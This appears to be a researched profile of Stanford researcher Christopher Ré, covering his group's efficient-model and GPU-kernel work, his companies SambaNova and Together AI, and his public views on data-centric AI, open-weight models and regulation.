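Ré's group has also tried to avoid the n × n comparison altogether. In January 2022 Hazy Research published posts on S4, short for structured state spaces, by Albert Gu, Karan Goel, Khaled Saab and Ré. S4 reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises everything so far. At each step it combines the old state with the new input:

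new state = A × old state + B × input

A and B are tables of numbers that control how much of the past the model keeps and how much of the input it adds. The state never grows, so doubling the text doubles the work instead of quadrupling it.

Models that rely on a running state are worse at exact recall. Attention can look back at any earlier token, but a running state has to compress the whole text into a fixed amount of space. If a phone number appears once in a long document, the state may no longer contain all its digits by the end. Based, a later model from the group, is meant to balance recall and efficiency by combining a running state with ordinary attention over a short stretch of recent text. Evo, a DNA model that Ré co-authored, also mixes attention with layers that need less computation. Such designs suit DNA because even a bacterium's genome can run to millions of letters.

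### ThunderKittens and the megakernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. FlashAttention is fast partly because it does all the steps of attention in one kernel, so the intermediate results never leave the chip. Writing such kernels is slow, specialised work. In 2024 the group released ThunderKittens, a set of building blocks for kernels. Together AI's *ThunderKittens* describes it as a simple language for writing fast kernels. The programmer works with tiles, which are small blocks of a larger table, much as FlashAttention does. The group has since extended the idea to AMD's chips and to several GPUs working together, and Hazy Research released *ThunderKittens 2.0* in February 2026.

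The group then tried to fit an entire model into one kernel. To write each token of a reply, a GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. Ordinary software runs the model as a long series of kernels, and the memory is underused while one finishes and the next starts. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single "megakernel" that runs a full pass through a small language model. On Nvidia's H100 chip, it used 78 percent of the available memory speed and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. The group was testing how quickly one short reply could come back, a case in which the gaps between kernels matter a great deal.

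Doctoral student Stuart Sul and Ré later wrote that building megakernels was "quite miserable". Even after creating a software layer to hide some of the complexity, they spent a couple of months fixing errors in how the processors coordinated.

In August 2026, Sul and Ré reported in *Retire the Abstractions* that they had built a more complicated megakernel without that layer, for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. AI coding agents handled the complexity, writing code directly for the target chip from rough instructions. Sul and Ré conclude that tools that exist to make GPU programming manageable for people will be retired, "probably next year, or maybe sooner". They count ThunderKittens among these tools, though they still maintain it and plan a version for Nvidia's next chips.

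Sul and Ré acknowledge that agents can't yet write a megakernel from a single request. Even for simpler kernels, the researchers still specify the overall design and some of the instructions to use. Teams that write custom megakernels also lose the shared testing that comes with many teams using ThunderKittens, so each has its own bugs to find. Deleting the layer was only safe because Sul and Ré had other ways to check the result, such as slower reference programs with known answers. They call themselves "a single, biased sample" because they already knew the field well, and they can't say whether the approach would work for a beginner. The post also gives no timings for the new megakernel.

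The team behind TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, came to a different conclusion a few months later. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes the team's view that agents should keep a small, stable compiler to build on, so that they don't have to reinvent the same tools for every kernel. Barber adds that each attempt an agent makes takes time and money. Sul and Ré also want to keep the tests and the accumulated knowledge, but the two sides disagree about whether a shared layer of code is still the best place to put them.

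Fused kernels are already used outside Stanford. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, says that a kernel combining all the calculation and communication in its mixture-of-experts layers now runs across tens of thousands of GPUs. It built the kernel after finding that communication between GPUs had become the main delay.

Ré's group has also begun to measure energy efficiency. "Intelligence Per Watt", its November 2025 study of models running on local devices such as laptops, scores each combination of model and chip on how accurate its answers are for the power it uses. If two systems are equally accurate and one draws half the power, it scores twice as high. According to Ré's Stanford home page, the project builds on the group's earlier work on dividing tasks between a user's device and the cloud.

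### SambaNova

Ré founded SambaNova in 2017 with Kunle Olukotun, a Stanford professor who designs processors, and Rodrigo Liang, a former Oracle executive who became its chief executive. According to the company's launch announcement, which MCADCafe republished as *SambaNova Systems Emerges from Stealth and Secures $56 Million*, its technology grew out of Ré and Olukotun's research, much of it funded by DARPA. GV, which Ré advises, co-led the $56 million first round.

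SambaNova makes chips that address the same memory problem in hardware. An ordinary processor fetches instructions one after another and often sends intermediate results back to memory. In TWIML AI's *Dataflow Computing for AI Inference with Kunle Olukotun* (2025), Olukotun explains that SambaNova's chip is instead reconfigured to match the model. One part of the chip might multiply two tables and pass the result straight to another part, which applies softmax. A megakernel does something similar in software on a general-purpose Nvidia chip.

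The chip uses three kinds of memory. In the previous generation, the largest and slowest can store hundreds of models, a faster one holds the model in use, and the fastest, on the chip itself, holds data for the current calculations. This lets a customer switch quickly between models.

Investors valued SambaNova at $5 billion in 2021, but by October 2025 it was looking for a buyer. Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) reported that a deal with Intel would probably value it below $5 billion. In December the price under discussion was about $1.6 billion including debt, according to Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also chairman of SambaNova, which his investment firms had long backed.

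Acquisition talks between Intel and SambaNova collapsed in January 2026. The next month SambaNova raised $350 million, with Intel's venture arm among the investors, and signed a partnership with Intel, according to CRN's *Intel Inks ‘Multiyear’ AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*. In July SambaNova (2026) announced $1 billion of new funding at a valuation of $11 billion, more than double its 2021 peak and about seven times the December figure. Investors were eager for alternatives to Nvidia, and Dina (2026), in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation*, wrote that the jump reflected their appetite as much as the company itself.

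The evidence for the performance of SambaNova's new SN50 chip comes mostly from the company itself, which said in February that the chip was up to five times as fast as competing chips and could run AI agents at a third of the cost of GPUs. A spokesperson told CRN that the speed figure came from internal tests and the cost figure from a model of typical installations. The decisions of large customers are somewhat better evidence. JPMorganChase has chosen the chips for its own data centres, although its infrastructure chief said the bank was still "looking forward to testing" their speed and security. In October 2026 Oracle announced plans to install SN50 systems for AI labs, according to *SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), a company release.

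SambaNova now also presents its chips for use alongside GPUs. Inference, or running a trained model to get its output, has two stages. The system first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the reply token by token, which depends more on memory. In November 2026 Intel and SambaNova demonstrated a system in which Intel's GPUs process the prompt and SN50 chips generate the reply. Peddie (2026) notes in *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* that the system can run in existing air-cooled data centres, but that the demonstration leaves questions about cost.

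### Together AI

Ré co-founded Together AI in June 2022 with Vipul Ved Prakash, Ce Zhang and Percy Liang, according to PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products. Together AI runs open-weight models for other businesses, so Ré's public case for open models fits the company's interests. It also rents out GPUs and helps customers adapt models to their own needs.

Most developers pay by the token. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so summarizing a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would cost three cents. Anyone with enough GPUs can offer the same model, so Together AI has to compete on price, speed and reliability. The company disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that some of the prompts customers sent to this service in June and July 2026 had leaked.

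In July 2026 Together AI raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Aramco Ventures led the round, and Nvidia, which supplies the company's chips, also invested (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*).

One of Together AI's main techniques is speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is much faster than writing them one by one. If the draft is good, the large model accepts most of it. Together AI's version keeps adjusting the small model to suit customers' requests. By the company's own figures, this speeds up some tasks by 400 percent, and its pay-by-token service is about twice as fast as the nearest competitor's.

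Together AI also draws directly on the Stanford research. It features FlashAttention and ThunderKittens among its publications. In its slides, the company describes megakernels it runs for a customer, Bland, as the product of research "started at Stanford and Together".

Together AI's newest tool, Together Compiler, takes the same approach as Sul and Ré, using AI agents to rewrite and merge a model's kernels. The company's *Polymorphic Inference* presents the tool as a way to keep models fast as chips and customers' requests change. In *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, the company reports that the agents' code produced 2,118 tokens per second on a B200 chip, 28 percent more than the 1,649 produced by megakernels that people had written.

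That figure supports the argument for coding agents, and "Retire the Abstractions" has no such figure. But it comes from the company selling the tool, and the test used Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Larger models often have to be spread over many GPUs, and communication between them can take up much of the time, as Cursor found. A gain on one chip doesn't show how much faster those models would run.

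## His public views on data, open models and AI risk

Ré has published most of his views on AI in short, informal posts on his research group's blog. He presents much of what he writes there as conjecture, and he ended one post by asking readers not to take him too seriously. He mainly argues that progress depends more on data than on model design, and that many groups should be able to build and own AI. He writes much less about risk in these posts.

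### Data-centric AI

From about 2016, members of Ré's group gave talks arguing that machine learning models were becoming commodities, interchangeable and available to anyone. They expected progress to come from training data instead. Most researchers at the time downloaded a standard dataset and competed to design a better model for it. In Hazy Research's *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*, published in June 2021, Ré called writing a new model "a beautiful refuge" from the mess of the real problem.

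His evidence came from benchmarks. He wrote that, in round numbers, better ways of feeding data to models had added ten points of accuracy after 2017, while new designs had added a few tenths of a point. Much of the gain came from data augmentation, which creates extra examples by altering existing ones, such as by cropping or rotating a photo. Everyone usually starts with the same dataset on such benchmarks, so the results show little about how much a developer could gain from a far larger one.

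Ré and Simran Arora, a member of his group, gave a more cautious version three months later in Hazy Research's *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*. They wrote that the balance between work on models and work on data swings back and forth, and that neither should replace the other. They saw it swinging towards data partly because statistics offers decades of theory about data but much less about neural networks. Another reason was that a doctor who sees a model fail usually understands the examples better than the code, and can correct them.

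In *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*, Ré and Arora (2022) applied the argument to large models. Free tools had already made deep learning widely available, but good descriptions of each user's own problem were still scarce. Ré and Arora expected the same to happen with foundation models, and predicted that smarter data collection would lead to smaller and better models.

Ré and Arora also criticised scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves as developers add parameters and training data. The formulas measure data in tokens, which they considered a crude proxy for information. A million copies of one page contain as many tokens as a million different pages of the same length, but a model learns far less from the copies. In April 2023 Ré restated the thesis in the title of another Hazy Research post, *In The ChatGPT Era, Your Data is More Valuable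 Than Ever*.

Much of the progress in language models has come from scale and reinforcement learning, and neither fits the thesis neatly. In the Chinchilla study (2022), which Ré and Arora discussed, DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two models needed about the same amount. The result supports the prediction that better use of data can make models smaller, but the improvement came from more text and did not require more careful selection.

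*Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) argues for careful data selection, citing CLIP and InstructGPT as examples. CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, learned from 400 million pairs, roughly 300 times the size of ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photos. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions with the help of only thousands of varied prompts from users. Quantity could explain much of CLIP's success, so InstructGPT is the better evidence for careful selection. Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate the effects of quantity and selection.

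In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training an existing model this way without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. People still had to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. Ré's broadest definition of data, as whatever describes the problem to the model, covers both, but with a definition that wide, hardly any advance could count against his thesis. If data means examples that people select or correct, it has been one source of progress among several.

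Ré and Arora had themselves recommended another source, more computation on each answer. Their group's method, Ask Me Anything, puts a question to a model through several imperfect prompts and combines the answers statistically, much as Snorkel combines the votes of labelling functions. They reported that it let an open model beat an OpenAI model with 30 times as many parameters on standard benchmarks. Today's reasoning models also use extra computation when they answer, so this part of the post has held up.

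### "AI's Linux Moment"

In a January 2023 post, *AI's Linux Moment*, Ré suggested that AI was about to have a movement like the one behind Linux, with open projects producing models that people would use widely and for a long time. Linux is a free operating system that volunteers began building in the 1990s and that now runs many of the world's servers. Small independent groups had already released a language model, GPT-J, and a huge collection of captioned images, LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had appeared soon after OpenAI's closed DALL·E 2. There were few open models to test when Ré and his colleagues started HELM, a benchmark for language models, but there were 15 by the time of the post.

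Ré acknowledged that OpenAI, Google or another company might build one model that could do all economically valuable work, but he thought a world of many models was more likely.

He was optimistic partly because much of the work in AI is collecting and refining data, which far more people can do than the specialised programming needed to contribute to Linux. The comparison has limits, because developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private. Programmers can send fixes back to Linux's shared code, but outsiders who adapt a finished model can't correct the data behind it. Training a leading model also takes more computing power than volunteers can usually get. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, wants the United States to maintain several labs with at least 10,000 advanced GPUs each.

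Ré also expected groups to want AI that reflects their own values. He gave the example of doctors and lawyers, who were already getting their own models and datasets and would have to settle the ethical questions themselves. They can retrain an open-weight model as they like, while the owner of a closed model decides how much customers can change it. But someone can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing to help with crimes.

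His third reason was that companies hold far more data than the public internet does, and are unlikely to hand it over for a single shared model. He therefore expected many to build their own tools. But a company can also use its private data with a rented closed model, by supplying the relevant documents with each question and signing a contract that limits what the provider does with them. Ré's argument is strongest where law or company policy forbids sending the data outside the company.

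### Can others catch up?

A world of many models also requires that other groups can match the leaders. In *Is AI Rare or Everywhere?* (March 2023), Ré argued that they can. He observed that most groups reached similar performance given enough time, and that gaps between leaders and laggards closed relatively quickly. He called this an "anti-replication crisis" because other fields worry that nobody can reproduce their results, while foundation models might be too easy to reproduce.

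Ré also asked whether the transformer was necessary. His group's Hyena model handled language well without attention, which suggested to him that researchers could have reached modern AI by several routes. Such designs have since proved weak at exact recall.

In May 2023 someone leaked a Google document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Hazy Research (2023) agreed that the technical advantage was shrinking but thought the big companies' customers and resources would still protect them. For example, few people had switched to Microsoft's Bing for search, even though many had started using ChatGPT.

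The group's main example of openness winning was PyTorch's success against TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. TensorFlow looked unbeatable at its release, but researchers moved to PyTorch, which was more open and whose developers, in the group's view, listened better to users. Google was also competing with its own software on its own chips, so it had to excel at everything at once, while its rivals could share the work. At the end of the post, the group worried about rumours that Google and OpenAI would stop sharing their research. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reported that technology companies were publishing less and that the secrecy might slow progress.

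The evidence since then mostly supports Ré. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of a model that, according to the venture capital firm a16z, performed comparably to the leading ones. But open models have not overtaken closed ones the way Linux overtook proprietary systems on servers. Together AI's *The frontier is open* acknowledged that closed models still led in areas such as reasoning, though it said the gaps had been shrinking.

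Many people also use open models. In a study with OpenRouter, a16z reported that Chinese open models accounted for up to 30 percent of AI use in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers use it to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap alternative. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

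Ré did not predict in his post that Chinese companies would take the lead in open models. He wrote mainly about volunteer groups, universities and Western start-ups. According to the ATOM Project, the United States has fallen behind in the performance and adoption of open models. One explanation for China's progress is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another. If Chinese labs depended on copying American models, they could never lead, and American companies could try to cut them off. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that distillation does not fully explain the Chinese labs' success, because it improves a model only to a limited extent and the labs have published innovations of their own.

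The supply of open models still depends on a few companies and their governments. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) warns that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Copies already released would keep working, but users could not count on the next version.

### National policy

Ré wrote about AI as a national issue in "The Great American AI Race", a March 2025 essay. In a summary posted on X from the Hazy Research account, he called for universities, industry and the US government to work together. He wanted to give the world the best chance of becoming "freer, better educated, and healthier", and described himself as "a mega bull on the US and open source AI".

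Those two enthusiasms can conflict. Anyone, including America's rivals, can download an American open-weight model, so publishing one gives away some of the lead that a race is supposed to secure. The usual reply is that influence comes from adoption. The R Street Institute argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will use whatever is available, which will be Chinese models if the United States restricts its own. This is a good reason for American companies to offer some open models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones, because many users abroad would be satisfied with less capable models.

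The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also championed open source. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* welcomes the plan but questions the idea of a single race, since AI is many technologies and different countries lead in different ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* raises a more political objection, describing how technology companies have used the fear of losing to China to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships. Ré's stated goals are broader than beating China, though his title uses the same language.

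### Risk and regulation

Ré has written more about making AI systems reliable than about their misuse. In a talk summarised in GOTO's *Software 2.0 and AI as an engineering discipline*, he called for new theory and practice to deal with AI's "failure modes" and keep systems robust over time. In *How Foundation Models Changed our Work*, Ré (2022) briefly cites alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a sign that researchers are only starting to learn how to program models with data. He takes no position in any of the posts on whether AI could escape human control.

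Ré commented most clearly on regulation in "Is AI Rare or Everywhere?", where he wrote that "maybe AI is dangerous like gunpowder and not like nuclear weapons". Governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling a scarce ingredient such as plutonium. He reasoned that if people all over the world can make AI, that approach may fail and "a very different regulatory idea may be required", but he did not say what that idea should be. He also suggested that big companies might be wrong to try to restrict foundation models. He introduced the comparison as crude and ended the post with "who knows".

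Advanced AI does need a scarce ingredient, computing power. According to Just Security, American strategy has for years relied on controlling access to such technologies, partly through export controls on advanced chips, though the publication questions whether this still works. Ré's own group had argued that the big companies' advantage in resources would last. The gunpowder comparison therefore fits older or smaller models better than the most capable ones, which few organisations can afford to train. It also fits the most capable models once a developer publishes their weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

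The main objection to open weights is that a company can't recall or control the copies once it has published them, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. If the company keeps the model closed, it can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), signed by more than 200 organisations, is the best-known defence of open weights. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and that many independent researchers can examine an open model. They also say that closed models can be stolen or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

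This reply is strong for models that add little to what attackers can already do. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* (2026) cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. But research on existing models can't show what attackers could do with a much more capable one. According to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the Biden administration advised against restricting weights but thought it too hard to predict whether the risks of open models would eventually outweigh the benefits.

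The reply also depends on open models continuing to trail closed ones. Many defenders can rent a closed model, so they don't always need open weights to keep up. While the gap lasts, defenders have some time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a tool as strong as today's best closed models.

### Financial interests

Ré has a financial interest in both of his main arguments. If models become cheap and interchangeable, customers have more to spend on what goes with them, such as data from Snorkel AI, chips from SambaNova and hosting from Together AI. Together AI and SambaNova signed the July letter, but its signatories are organisations, not individuals, so it is not evidence of Ré's own views on each point.

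Ré's group was making the case for data in talks from 2016, three years before the launch of Snorkel AI, which later used the argument in its marketing. Snorkel AI's *Snorkel’s Journey to Data-Centric AI, with Chris Ré* (2021) introduces one of his talks by describing the company as leading businesses' shift to data-centric AI.

Ré co-founded Together AI seven months before publishing "AI's Linux Moment", which forecasts that no single big model will dominate. Jamie de Guerre, an executive at the company, told The Stack Overflow Podcast that its founders started from the same premise. Together AI says that Ré and the others founded it because developers need a new kind of cloud service to benefit from open-source AI. In "AI's Linux Moment", Ré praised Together twice without telling readers that he had co-founded it. He now lists his business interests on a Stanford page.
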